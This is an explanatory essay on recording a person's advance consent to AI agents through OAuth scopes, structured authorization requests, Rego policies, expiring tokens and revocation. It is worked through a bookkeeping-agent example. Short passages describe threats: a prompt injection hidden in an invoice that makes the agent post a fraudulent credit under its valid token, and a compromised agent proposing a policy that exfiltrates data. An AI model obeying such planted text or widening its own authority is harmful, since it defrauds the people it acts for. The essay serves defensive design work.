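# Scoped, expiring delegation credentials as a record of standing consent to AI agents

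## What must a credential record to stand for consent given in advance?

Standing consent is permission that a person gives in advance for a range of later acts, instead of approving each one separately. Customers give it when they sign a direct debit, as do patients who let a hospital keep a blood sample for research that nobody has designed yet. People now also give it to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through other services, for example by reading mail, editing files or paying bills. An agent that needed approval for every step would save its user little work, so the user gives one permission at the start. The services that the agent uses then need a way to check each later request against that permission.

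That check usually relies on a credential, a digital object that a service examines before it allows a request. Web services commonly issue credentials through OAuth, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An OAuth credential typically lists the kinds of access it allows and has an expiry time. Whether that is enough depends on how much the person decided when they gave permission.

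### What the permission has to settle

Take an invented example. The owner of a small shop keeps her accounts with an online accounting service. She lets a bookkeeping agent work on them until 31 December, on these terms:

1. The agent may read invoices issued from July to September.
2. It may post corrections of under $500 each.
3. The corrections must come to under $3,000 in total.
4. It may use what it reads only to reconcile that quarter's accounts.
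5. It must stop posting while an auditor's review is open.
6. It may let a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the work, read the invoices but not post.

A credential that stands for consent given in advance must record who permits whom, which acts are allowed, for what purpose, under what conditions, until when, and how the person can withdraw permission. A careful owner might specify the same things to a human bookkeeper.

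The owner is the principal here, the person or organisation whose permission the agent acts under. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the party who delegates from the people affected by the agent's acts, because those people may not have given permission but still need a way to complain. A supplier is in that position if the agent makes a mistaken correction to its invoice.

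The acts look simple until the third term. Seven corrections of $450 each satisfy the second term but together break the third, so somebody has to keep a running total. The fourth term governs what happens to information after the agent has read it, and the fifth depends on a fact that may change any day before the end of December. The owner has not mentioned withdrawal, but it matters whether she can end the permission tonight or is bound by it until New Year.

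Medical researchers have argued for years over consent given in advance. Biobanks, which collect human samples and health data for research, ask donors to consent to studies that nobody has planned yet. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (Wiertz and Boldt, 2022) describes the traditional model, specific consent, in which a donor hears about one study and agrees to that study. Specific consent is expensive to run for a large collection. It may also tire donors, who are likely to stop paying attention and agree out of habit if they have to review similar information repeatedly.

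The alternatives differ in how much the donor decides at the start. Blanket consent covers every future use. Broad consent is also given once, but *Context-Relative Norms Determine the Appropriate Type of Consent in Clinical Biobanks* considers it crucial that ethics committees check that later uses stay within the biobank's scope. Wiertz and Boldt find no common standard for where broad consent ends and unrestricted consent begins. Under tiered consent, donors choose categories of research. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* gives the example of a donor who allows all future cancer research and nothing else. Dynamic consent uses an online platform where donors receive updates and can answer new requests as they arrive. In a variant that *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* calls dynamic meta consent, donors write rules that approve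 or reject studies, so they don't have to decide on each one.

The shop owner's permission resembles tiered consent with some rules of that last kind added. According to *Understanding Broad Consent*, a paper from the biobank literature, a broad consent has to describe the general types of research, the information or samples researchers might use, the kinds of institutions that might use them, and how long storage and use may last, even if that is "indefinitely". The description must be good enough for a reasonable person to conclude that they would agree. It doesn't have to list every conceivable study, which would be neither possible nor desirable.

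But a biobank has a committee to read each new proposal and decide whether it fits. An accounting service may receive an agent's requests many times a minute, and its software has to check each one against written terms. Wording that a committee could interpret sensibly gives the software little basis for accepting or refusing a request.

### How OAuth turns a yes into a credential

The owner's act of consenting is distinct from the record of that act, and both are distinct from the credential that lets software rely on the consent. European data protection law, as *Biobanking in health care* summarises it, treats consent as an act that a person performs by a statement or some other clear action. (The law's further tests of valid consent are a separate matter.) The act is over in a moment, leaving an entry in a database and a credential in the agent's possession.

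OAuth has a place for each. Before OAuth, a program that needed someone's data typically used that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The program had to store the password, and it gained far more access than it needed. The owner could not limit how long the access lasted or which data it covered. To revoke one program's access, she had to change the password, which cut off every other program too. Anyone who broke into the program got the password and all the data it protected. A bookkeeping agent with a shop owner's password could read every invoice she has issued and post any entry.

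OAuth gives the program its own credential. Hardt defines four roles. The resource owner, here the shop owner, can grant access to the data. The client, here the bookkeeping agent, is the application that asks for access. The authorization server obtains the owner's permission and issues tokens, and the resource server holds the data and checks those tokens. The accounting service might well run both servers, though OAuth does not require it.

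In the most familiar version, the authorization-code flow, the parties proceed like this:

1. The agent sends the owner's browser to the authorization server, together with the agent's identifier, the kinds of access it wants, and an address to which the browser should return.
2. The authorization server has the owner log in, and establishes whether she allows or refuses the request. Usually this means a consent page with a button.
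3. If she allows it, the server sends her browser back to the agent's address with an authorization code. Hardt recommends that the code last ten minutes at most, and the agent may use it only once.
4. The agent sends the code straight to the authorization server and proves its own identity.
5. The server checks the code, the agent and the return address. If all three are in order, it issues an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token, which the agent can later exchange for new access tokens.

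The agent then presents the access token with each request to the resource server. At no point does it see the owner's password.

The owner acts in step 2. The grant is the server's record of what she allowed, and the access token is the credential that the agent uses from day to day. Hardt's term "authorization grant" can confuse newcomers because it refers to a credential, such as the code in step 3, which the client exchanges for a token.

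### What a token contains

Hardt leaves the format of access tokens open. A token may be a meaningless string that points to information on a server, or it may carry the information itself under a digital signature. For the signed kind, many services use the JSON Web Token (JWT), a short list of labelled values called claims, and Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, sets out a standard selection of them. An invented token for the bookkeeping agent, with simplified server names, could look like this once decoded:

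```json
{
  "iss": "accounts-login",
  "sub": "shop-owner-4471",
  "aud": "accounts-data",
  "client_id": "bookkeeping-agent",
  "scope": "invoices.read corrections.post",
  "iat": 1791795600,
  "exp": 1791799200,
  "jti": "b7e2c9"
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorization server. The subject (`sub`) is the owner, and the agent appears separately as the client. The audience (`aud`) is the resource server that should accept the token. The scope is a space-separated list of labels for kinds of access, and the authorization server defines the labels. The two long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970. The token is issued at 09:00 UTC on 12 October 2026 and expires (`exp`) one hour later. The last claim is a serial number.

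Bertocci's profile sets no maximum token lifetime, so a one-hour limit is optional, and the token in the profile's example is valid for about 245 days. A resource server that receives a token must verify its type and signature, check that the issuer matches the one it expects and that the audience includes the server itself, and confirm that the token has not expired. It must reject the token if any check fails.

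The token omits most of the owner's terms. It covers reading invoices and posting corrections, but not the terms about July to September, the $500 and $3,000 amounts, reconciliation, auditors or sub-agents. It also omits the 31 December date, because its one-hour lifetime applies only to the token itself, while the longer period belongs to the underlying grant. An authorization server could recover some of this detail by defining narrower labels or accepting a more structured request, but a label cannot keep a running total.

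*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the IETF's planned successor to the 2012 standard and still a working-group draft in September 2026, explains this sparseness. The authorization server evaluates the access policies once, when it creates a token, and the resource server then only has to validate the token. Without OAuth, each resource server would have to evaluate the policies on every request or consult a central server that did. Validating a token takes little computation and is easy to distribute, but it suits the owner's fifth term badly. If the auditor opens a review at ten past nine, the token issued at nine still passes every check on Bertocci's list until ten. Bertocci advises resource servers to combine a token's scopes with any other contextual information they have, so the accounting service could still refuse the posting. How it should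 do so is outside that standard.

Act, record and credential can fail to match in other ways. If the owner has all six terms in mind but the consent page has two lines, the record holds only those two lines. A token may be narrower than the grant, which Hardt expressly allows. A token may also exist without any click by the owner, because the authorization server may obtain its decision by asking her "or by establishing approval via other means". If she changes her mind, the record stays the same until she, or someone acting for her, changes it. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an agent's context or its saved task record as lasting authority, and an agent that still has the owner's instructions on file in January no longer has permission to act on them.

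### Why agents strain the design

Hardt's usual example of OAuth is a printing service that gets access to a user's photos. The user can guess what the service will do with them. An agent is harder to predict. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

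A button click in an ordinary application expresses intent fairly clearly. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, points out that people instruct agents through loose text, forwarded email threads, scanned invoices and voice messages. The agent must then infer from this material how much authority it has received. "Sort out the third quarter" could mean the owner's six terms or much more.

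Asking for approval each time does not solve the problem. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards whatever draws the most clicks. That instruction could produce hundreds of separate requests within seconds, and an analyst who had to approve each one would soon approve them all without looking, much as tired biobank donors do. So the permission has to be broad enough to cover steps that nobody has listed, which conflicts with the security principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access it needs. I think this is the hardest part of the problem, and better token formats alone will not solve it.

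Long tasks and multiple agents or users make the problem harder. An agent may still be working hours or days after its user has left, when nobody is there to answer its questions. It may hand tasks to other agents, and Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth 2.0 handles one step of delegation well but cannot chain several. It may also serve a team in a shared chat channel where each member has different access rights, and South knows of no popular protocol for that case.

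South judges that OAuth still works well for agents when the agent stays within one organisation's systems and the user is present, and much of the bookkeeping job fits that description. But many agents do not use even OAuth. Some operate a browser as if they were the user, which bypasses the token checks altogether. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings used by several programs. A shared key does not distinguish the bookkeeping agent from the other programs that use it, so the shop owner's terms would have to be recorded elsewhere, perhaps only in the agent's instructions.

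## What can OAuth scopes and structured requests express?

The token in the bookkeeping example carried two labels, `invoices.read` and `corrections.post`, which captured very little of what the shop owner had decided. This is partly a limit of the scope format. OAuth has since gained a structured format that holds dates and amounts, and some recent drafts for agents go further by putting a short program in the request. These formats let the owner record more of her terms, but they depend on services to interpret those terms correctly.

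### Scopes

Hardt lets each authorization server choose and define its own scope labels, and sets only a few rules for them. Labels are case-sensitive and may contain any printable ASCII character except the space, double quotation mark and backslash. Their order doesn't matter, and each label adds a further range of access.

Because labels only add access, limits are awkward to write. Suppose the accounting service offered a label `under500`. Next to `corrections.post` it would formally add a range of access, although the owner wants it to take some away. The service can avoid this by folding the limit into the permission, and the owner's first two terms would then look like this:

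```
invoices.read.2026q3 corrections.post.under500
```

This works only if the service has defined both labels. A customer who prefers a $400 limit needs another one. The syntax allows a label like `corrections.post:max=500`, but this would be the service's private notation, which every agent's developer must learn. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart home with hundreds of devices. If each setting, such as the brightness of the bedroom light, had a separate label, the resident would have to approve thousands of scopes.

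Services often use broad labels instead. Google's label for sending mail ends in `gmail.send`. An application that holds it can send messages from the user's account but cannot read the mailbox. That separation is useful, but the same label covers a reply to one customer and an advertisement to ten thousand strangers. It does not name a recipient, limit the content or number of messages, or identify the task they belong to. If a message promises a customer a refund, the label does not limit the amount. A calendar label such as `calendar.write`, which Chen and colleagues use in their examples, is similarly broad and could cover one new entry for Saturday or changes to every meeting next month.

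An authorization server may ignore some or all of the scopes that a client requests, but it must then inform the client of the scope it granted. If the client does not specify a scope, the server either applies a default or refuses the request.

### Tying a token to one service

A short label can also be ambiguous about where it applies. An email service and a cloud storage service might both accept a scope called `read`. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) adds a request parameter in which the client identifies the resource it wants to reach. The authorization server can then put that service in the token's audience claim, and other services should reject the token when they check it.

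A token for the shop owner's accounting data should therefore fail at her bank, even if both services use the same label. This restriction does not limit which invoices the agent may read at the accounting service.

### Structured requests, field by field

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RAR), a May 2023 standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, supports more detailed permissions than scopes. Its motivating examples include a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant, and read access to one directory combined with write access to one file. RAR adds a request parameter called `authorization_details`, which holds a list of entries in JSON, a common text format for labelled data. Each entry must have a `type` and can also use five optional fields that the standard defines for reuse across services.

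| Field | What it holds | Possible value for the bookkeeping job |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | The kind of permission, which determines the other fields an entry may contain | `accounting_corrections` |
| `locations` | The servers where the permission applies | `accounts-data` |
| `actions` | The kinds of action | `post` |
| `datatypes` | The kinds of data | `invoices` |
| `identifier` | One specific resource | `shop-ledger-4471` |
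| `privileges` | A type or level of privilege | `external-bookkeeper` |

None of these fields has an obvious place for a date or an amount. The designers of a service add such fields themselves when they define a type. With two invented types, the owner's first two terms could read:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "accounting_invoices",
    "locations": ["accounts-data"],
    "identifier": "shop-ledger-4471",
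    "actions": ["read"],
    "issuedFrom": "2026-07-01",
    "issuedTo": "2026-09-30"
  },
  {
    "type": "accounting_corrections",
    "locations": ["accounts-data"],
    "identifier": "shop-ledger-4471",
    "actions": ["post"],
    "amountBelow": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "500.00" }
  }
]
```

The owner's terms need two entries because a single entry covers every combination of the actions and data types it lists. An entry with the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `contacts` and `photos` covers all four combinations. If the owner's terms were in one entry, with `read` and `post` as actions and invoices and corrections as data types, the agent would also be asking to post invoices.

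A customer who wants a $400 limit now changes a number, and the service needs no new label. But the service must still define exactly what the number means. A correction of minus $600 is below 500, so unless `amountBelow` refers to the size of the correction regardless of sign, the agent could reduce a customer's bill by any amount. The definition must also cover corrections in euros.

RAR lets the authorization server add details that the agent could not know when it made the request. If the owner runs two shops with separate ledgers, the agent can ask to read invoices without naming a ledger. The owner then chooses one on the consent page, and the server adds its identifier to the entry. Lodderstedt and colleagues illustrate the same procedure with bank accounts and medical records. The stored entry is a better record of consent than a scope because it can contain the owner's selection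 as well as the client's request.

### Who has to understand the fields?

The authorization server must refuse the request and return the error `invalid_authorization_details` if the entry has an unknown type, an unknown field, an invalid value or a missing required field. So if an agent sends `amountBelow` to a server that supports RAR but has not defined that field, the server must refuse the request rather than ignore the limit and issue a token.

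An older server that does not support RAR will not run these checks. Hardt requires authorization servers to ignore request parameters they do not recognise, so an older server would skip all the entries. If the agent had also sent the plain scope `corrections.post`, it could receive permission to post corrections of any size. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow scopes and authorization details in one request so that services can migrate gradually, but they recommend that each service use only one. An agent that checks can detect the problem, because servers that support RAR list their types in published metadata and must return the granted details with the token.

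The resource server also needs the details, because it is the server that can stop a $700 correction. The authorization server must make them available, for example as a claim inside the access token or in its response when the resource server queries it about a token. How the resource server processes the entries is up to each deployment. If its software checks `actions` but skips `amountBelow`, the $700 correction goes through even though the grant records a $500 limit.

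Agents' developers also need to know which fields a service accepts, but RAR does not provide a standard description of them. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), an Internet-Draft of June 2026, proposes metadata that clients can look up and standard errors for requests with too little detail. These would help an agent using a service for the first time, though two services could still define a field called `amountBelow` differently.

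### Comparing two permissions

Software often has to decide whether one permission is narrower than another. An agent allowed to read invoices and post corrections might request a read-only token, and the authorization server should be able to issue it without asking the owner again. In a banking example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, the server checks that the earlier approval contains an entry of the same type, that the approved actions include the requested one, and that the approval covers all the requested locations.

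Those checks work for that type of entry but may fail for others. Some services define `write` to include `read`, while others keep the two separate. In the bookkeeping entries, a lower `amountBelow` narrows the permission, but an earlier `issuedFrom` widens it. RAR therefore has no standard method for comparing two arbitrary entries, and the RAR specification warns against relying on a simple text comparison.

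Scopes have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) would let an agent drop `drive.read` from a request that already contains `drive.write`, but only if the authorization domain defines `drive.write` as including `drive.read`.

### Putting a policy in the request

An RAR entry contains values, and the service's own code determines how to apply them. A policy also contains the rule for applying them. A policy engine is a program that takes a policy written in the Rego language and the facts of a request, and returns a decision to allow or deny it. *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an RAR type that carries a Rego policy. The *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), by the same group from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, combines this RAR type with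 other OAuth extensions. When the group submitted the framework in July 2026, both documents were version 00 Internet-Drafts that no working group had adopted.

The framework works as follows:

1. The agent sends the authorization server a proposed policy, together with evidence of the user's identity from the service where the user normally logs in.
2. The server checks the policy's syntax and safety, then returns an address where the user can give consent.
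3. The user reads a description of the operation and approves or refuses it, while the agent checks back for the result.
4. If the user approves, the server issues a token with a reference to the policy and a signed record of the user's confirmation.
5. On each request, the resource server passes the policy and the facts of the request to a policy engine, and carries out or refuses the operation accordingly.

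Scopes are optional in this design. They can mark an outer boundary, within which the policy sets the detailed conditions. A policy for part of the bookkeeping job might look like this:

```rego
package bookkeeping

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action == "read_invoice"
  input.invoice.issued >= "2026-07-01"
  input.invoice.issued <= "2026-09-30"
}

allow if {
  input.action == "post_correction"
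  input.correction.currency == "USD"
  abs(input.correction.amount) < 500
  input.audit_open == false
}
```

The policy allows a request that satisfies every line of either `allow` block and denies all others. The second block handles negative amounts by using `abs` to remove the sign. It also covers the owner's fifth term, the stop during an audit, as long as the accounting service includes with each request whether an audit is under way. The $3,000 total would still need a running sum kept outside the policy.

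So a policy can hold conditions that RAR types would each have to define separately, but few shop owners could check such a policy. For example, `not input.audit_open` looks equivalent to the last condition above, but the two differ when the accounting service fails to supply the audit fact. In Rego, the condition above then fails, which stops the posting, while `not input.audit_open` holds, so the agent could keep posting.

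Users would therefore rely on a plain description, which can differ from the policy. One example policy in the framework allows purchases up to and including $50, but the draft's sample consent text, "Add items under $50 to cart", excludes items at exactly $50. The discrepancy is trivial in a shopping cart, but it slipped into a draft written by authorization specialists.

In this design the agent also proposes the limits on its own authority. Liu and colleagues assume that the agent's authorization code is trustworthy but that the language model is not, and they rely on the user-approved policy to limit the model's actions. The server's review of the policy is important because a compromised agent could submit one that exhausts the policy engine or sends data elsewhere. The draft therefore recommends limits on policy size and on functions that use the network. A token that contains a long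 policy may also exceed the usual size limits for request headers, so the draft suggests storing the policy on a server and putting only its address in the token.

Policies are also harder to compare than lists of actions. When one agent delegates work to another, the framework has the authorization server check that the second agent's policy permits no more than the first agent's. The server can check a list by looking for each action in the approved list, but for two arbitrary policies it would have to establish that no possible request passes the second and fails the first. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, could replace Rego in an RAR entry. Its designers restricted the language partly so that software could analyse policies in this way, but the restrictions also mean that Cedar cannot express everything that Rego can. Comparison would be easier still if the authorization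 server supported only a few fixed policy templates, but that would be close to using ordinary RAR types again.

### Scopes in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface between AI applications and the servers that offer tools or data. MCP uses ordinary scopes. The previous version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), made support for authorization optional and covered connections over HTTP. The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), dated 28 July, recommends that servers name the scopes they require in the HTTP header used to request authorization from a client.

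If the accounting service ran an MCP server, the bookkeeping agent might first call a tool that lists invoices. The server would refuse the call and name `invoices.read` as the required scope, and the agent would send the owner to a consent page. If the agent later tried to post a correction, the server would return an insufficient-scope error naming `corrections.post`, and the owner would see a second consent page. Requesting additional scopes this way is called step-up authorization in MCP. The requested scopes would not include the $500 limit unless the service had built it into a scope label.

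The agent's permissions tend to grow over time. Draft text that Model Context Protocol published before the July release advises clients to request their earlier scopes again each time they ask for more, so that they keep access they need for other operations. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the released version in the same way. The first request can also be broad. According to notes by spinchange on an earlier version, if a server refuses a request without naming any scopes, the client asks for all the scopes the server advertises, because a general-purpose client usually knows too little about the service to choose fewer.

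Jia and Peng, who work at Huawei, propose that each tool's description list the scopes it needs, which MCP had not standardised when they wrote in February 2026. An agent could then add up the scopes for a whole job and ask for consent once. This spares the owner repeated prompts, but the agent gets all the scopes at the start and can still read and post after the last correction. To limit this access, they would have the agent exchange its token for a narrower one after each step and revoke it at the end. They acknowledge that people may approve a long list of scopes without understanding it, and suggest grouping the list by steps of the job. Version 00 of their draft was set to expire on 14 August 2026.

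WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes an agent that asks a server to delete a production database, using a token with the scope `admin:write` that the user approved three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the request proceeds. Step-up authorization does not help because no scope is missing. WorkOS has a commercial interest in the problem, but the example follows from how scopes work.

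### Needs that remain unmet

An individual Internet-Draft by Chen and colleagues at China Mobile, Huawei and the Chinese domain registry CNNIC (version 02, August 2026) collects eleven use cases for agents and compares them with OAuth and its extensions. In the first, Alice asks an assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. On Tuesday afternoon, after the assistant has found a park, Alice gets a consent page for `parks.book` and `calendar.write`. She might not connect the request with the picnic. Even if she does, she can only grant or deny the request, and can't ask which park the assistant chose or whether there is a fee.

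Chen and colleagues find no standard way for the agent to send the reason for a request through the authorization server to the user, or for the user to ask a question before deciding. They also object that plain scopes cannot express conditions such as a cap of 100 downloads an hour or a routine that runs only at seven on weekdays. Their other complaints include weak support for chains of agents and the lack of a standard command to revoke everything connected with one task.

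Chen and colleagues mainly criticize RAR for assuming that the agent knows the values when it makes the request. The assistant cannot state the cost of a park shelter before it has found one. This criticism seems too strong, because RAR does not require exact values. In the bookkeeping entry, `amountBelow` sets a ceiling for corrections that nobody has calculated yet. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work let users approve bounds, such as $100 for picnic supplies within ten miles. A service can already define an RAR type with fields for both limits. But there is no shared definition that many services would interpret alike, and no standard way to check a later booking against the bounds.

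Even with shared definitions, a more basic problem would remain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) observes that an agent with a valid token may still lack authority for the specific request it makes. Scopes, RAR entries and policies can narrow that gap by describing the permitted operation more closely, but they describe what the agent may do to a resource and not why. The shop owner allowed the agent to read a July invoice so that it could reconcile the quarter. If the agent reads the same invoice to find out which customers pay late, the accounting service receives an identical request. The designers of an RAR type could add a `purpose` field, and one Internet-Draft defines an entry type that refers to an approved task. The accounting service would then have a record of the owner's stated reason, but it would still have to rely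 on the agent's claim that a particular request served that reason.

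## How long does the permission last, and how is it withdrawn?

Software can check an end date more easily than a purpose. But the bookkeeping token expired after an hour, not on the shop owner's end date of 31 December. How long her permission lasts depends on three separate lifetimes.

### Three lifetimes

| What expires | Invented example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Ten minutes after issue | The agent exchanges its refresh token for a new access token without involving the owner |
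| Refresh token | 30 days after its last use | The agent goes through the authorization flow again, and the owner may or may not see a consent page |
| Grant | One year after approval | The authorization server issues no more tokens until the owner gives permission again |

Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do with a stolen one, but they do not shorten the permission. An agent that works around the clock on ten-minute tokens uses 52,560 of them in a year, all under consent the owner gave with one click. Each token shows only ten minutes of access, so examining one would not reveal that the consent behind it lasts a year.

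The refresh token's lifetime is also a poor guide to what the owner decided. The IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* recommends that refresh tokens expire when a client has not used them for some time, and leaves the period to the authorization server. This makes sense for an app that a person opens, because someone who stops opening it has probably lost interest. But an agent that checks the ledger every night keeps its refresh token from expiring, even if the owner forgot about the agent months ago. An agent that runs once a quarter would lose a refresh token that expires after 30 days without use, even though the owner still wants the work done.

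Agents often cannot find out when these longer periods end. The `expires_in` value returned with a token applies only to the access token. According to *Refresh Tokens*, an online guide for developers, servers intentionally never give the client a refresh token's expiry date, because the client could do nothing useful with it. This reason is less convincing for an agent with weeks of work ahead. If the agent could see that its permission would end on Friday, it could finish the important entries first, or ask the owner for more time while she was still at her desk.

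*OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) proposes returning two expiration dates with the token, one for the refresh token and one for the user's authorization. Watson works at Google, and the IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the draft, which reached version 02 in May 2026. The first version, from June 2025, was titled *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Consent Expiration*, but by October Watson had replaced "consent" with "authorization". The newer word is more accurate, since the date shows when the server's record of the authorization ends, not whether the owner still agrees.

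A single expiry date may also be too few if a user wants different lifetimes for different scopes. A participant called Ben raised this problem when the working group considered adopting the draft in November 2025. For example, the shop owner might let the agent read invoices until 31 December but post corrections only until 15 November. Ben listed four possible answers: a list of dates matching the list of scopes, the earliest date for everything, a date field in RAR entries, or a separate token for each lifetime. Using the earliest date is the simplest to implement, but here the agent would lose read access to invoices six weeks early.

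Kumar's *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (2026) requires the consent page to show the owner the requested duration, and it never allows a refresh to extend the grant. If the agent passes part of its authority to another agent, the new token may not outlive the one it came from. These rules are sensible, but the document is an individual Internet-Draft (version 02, August 2026), and Kumar describes its reference implementation as incomplete.

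### What short tokens and keys protect against

A thief who copies a ten-minute access token has ten minutes at most. A stolen refresh token is worth far more, because the thief can keep exchanging it for new access tokens until the refresh token or the grant ends. One defence is refresh-token rotation, in which each refresh token works only once:

1. The agent exchanges refresh token A for a new access token and refresh token B. The server invalidates A but remembers that A and B belong to the same grant.
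2. A thief who copied A earlier tries to use it.
3. The server recognises A as an old token and revokes B.

If the thief uses A first, the agent's own attempt to use it alerts the server. The server can't tell which of the two is the thief, so it cuts off both, and the agent needs a fresh authorization.

Rotation can also fail when no token has been stolen. Suppose the server has replaced A with B, but the connection drops before B reaches the agent. The agent tries A again, which looks exactly like theft. If this happens overnight, nobody is there to approve a new grant, and the work stops. Kumar allows servers to offer a short recovery period, recommended to last no more than 300 seconds, during which an agent can prove that it is repeating the same request. The server then returns the tokens it had already issued. It must not create new ones or extend any lifetime.

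The other defence is to tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a copy of the token alone is useless. The IETF guidance describes two methods in use. In mutual TLS, the agent opens the encrypted connection by proving that it holds a private key. The authorization server links the token to a fingerprint of the matching public key, and the resource server compares that fingerprint with the key on the connection. In Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the agent uses its private key to sign a small proof for each request. DPoP works at the application level and does not depend on certificates in the connection.

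Agents especially need such protection. Kumar points out that they may pass data through tools, logs, prompts and subprocesses, and a token can leak from any of these. If the token were tied to a key that never leaves the agent's secure storage, someone who found the token in a log would have little use for it.

But key binding fails if an attacker also obtains the key or takes control of the software that uses it. Storing the key in a hardware module stops the attacker from copying it, but an attacker who controls the software can still have the module sign requests while the agent is running.

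Key binding also doesn't prevent misuse by the rightful holder. Suppose an invoice contains hidden text instructing the bookkeeping agent to post a $450 credit to a fraudulent customer, and the agent's language model follows the instruction. The agent signs the request with its own key and presents its own valid token. The accounting service can verify that the right agent sent the request, and has no reason to refuse it.

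### Withdrawing permission

The owner notices the credit at 09:02 and wants the agent stopped. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the OAuth standard for revoking tokens, defines a request that the client sends to the authorization server when it no longer needs a token, for example because the user has logged out or uninstalled the app. It does not define a way for the owner to revoke the token herself. The client here is the agent, and an owner who distrusts her agent can hardly rely on it to send the request.

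She normally goes to the authorization server instead. *Grant-management endpoint*, from the login software company Ping Identity, describes a page where users can view and revoke the continuing permissions they have given. Ping Identity notes that the page is not part of the OAuth specification but that many providers offer something similar. The owner has to know that the page exists and which company runs it. If her agent uses her accounting service, her bank and her email, she may have to visit three such pages.

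How quickly the owner's click to revoke permission stops the agent depends on how the services check tokens. The revocation standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If the accounting service checks just the signature and the expiry time, as many services do for speed, revocation has no effect on an access token the agent already holds. A ten-minute token issued at 09:00 and revoked at 09:02 still works until 09:10, so an agent making one request a second could send 480 more requests. If each one posted a $450 correction and the service kept no running total, the agent could post $216,000 after the owner had withdrawn her permission. With a one-hour token, it could send 3,480 requests.

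The accounting service can close most of this gap by asking the authorization server whether the token is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines this query for resource servers. Before reporting a token as active, the authorization server must check every condition that applies to it, including expiry and revocation. It can also return the token's scopes and the identities of the user and the client. If the token is inactive, the server should return only that fact, so the response does not show whether the owner withdrew permission or the token expired.

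Checking a token with the authorization server on every request adds to the server's load, so Richer lets resource servers cache the answer for a while. A revoked token can still work during that time. Here is how the choices compare for an agent that sends one request a second and has its ten-minute token revoked after two minutes.

| How the accounting service checks the token | Requests it accepts after revocation | Queries to the authorization server per hour |
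|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | 480 | 0 |
| Introspection, with each answer kept for one minute | Up to 60 | 60 |
| Introspection for every request | None, apart from brief delays between servers | 3,600 |

A query for each posted correction seems a small burden, and a one-minute delay probably does little harm when an agent reads old invoices. The same service could use both settings.

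The authorization server can also notify a service of a withdrawal without waiting for a query. Lodderstedt and colleagues mentioned direct communication between the authorization server and the service in 2013 but noted that no standard covered it. The OpenID Foundation has since published standard messages for security events, such as the end of a user's session. A service that receives one can refuse the affected tokens at once. It has to remember them only until they would have expired, so short token lifetimes keep its list short. If a message is lost, the service may keep accepting the tokens until they expire.

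The IETF's *Token Status List*, a working-group draft, lets an issuer publish the current status of many signed tokens in one list, which services can download instead of asking about each token. A service that downloads the list every five minutes may still accept a revoked token for up to five minutes. The IETF's *Global Token Revocation*, an individual draft, lets a company's security software or login provider ask a server to revoke all of a user's tokens. That would be appropriate if someone had taken over the owner's account, but it is excessive for stopping one bookkeeping agent, because it would also cut off the owner's other apps and agents at that server.

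None of these mechanisms undoes what the agent has already done. The agent keeps any invoice data it copied, and somebody has to reverse the false credit by hand.

### Managing the grant itself

Revoking a token may leave the underlying grant of permission in place, and the authorization server could then let the agent reconnect under that grant. This is convenient if the agent was only discarding an old credential, but alarming if the owner thought she had ended the arrangement.

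Lodderstedt, Low and Postnikov (2023), in *Grant Management for OAuth 2.0*, give the grant an identifier of its own. The draft comes from FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's group for high-security uses of OAuth such as banking. It separates the grant from consent, which it treats as a legal concept that can lead to a grant and may carry duties such as keeping records. With the identifier, a client can do four things:

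- look up what a grant currently contains and, where the server supplies them, the dates on which it began and will end
- add permissions to the grant, or extend its duration
- replace the contents of the grant with a new set of permissions
- revoke the grant

Looking up or revoking a permission happens outside the authorization flow, but adding or replacing one goes through it, because the designers assume that such changes almost always need the user's involvement.

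If the same agent also prepares the shop owner's tax return, she could use this to give each job its own grant and end the tax work without affecting the bookkeeping. Revoking a grant must end all refresh tokens issued under it. It should also end the access tokens, but this is again only a recommendation, so the 480 requests remain possible. Similarly, if the owner narrows a grant from "read and post" to "read", an older token can still allow posting until it expires, unless the server revokes it separately.

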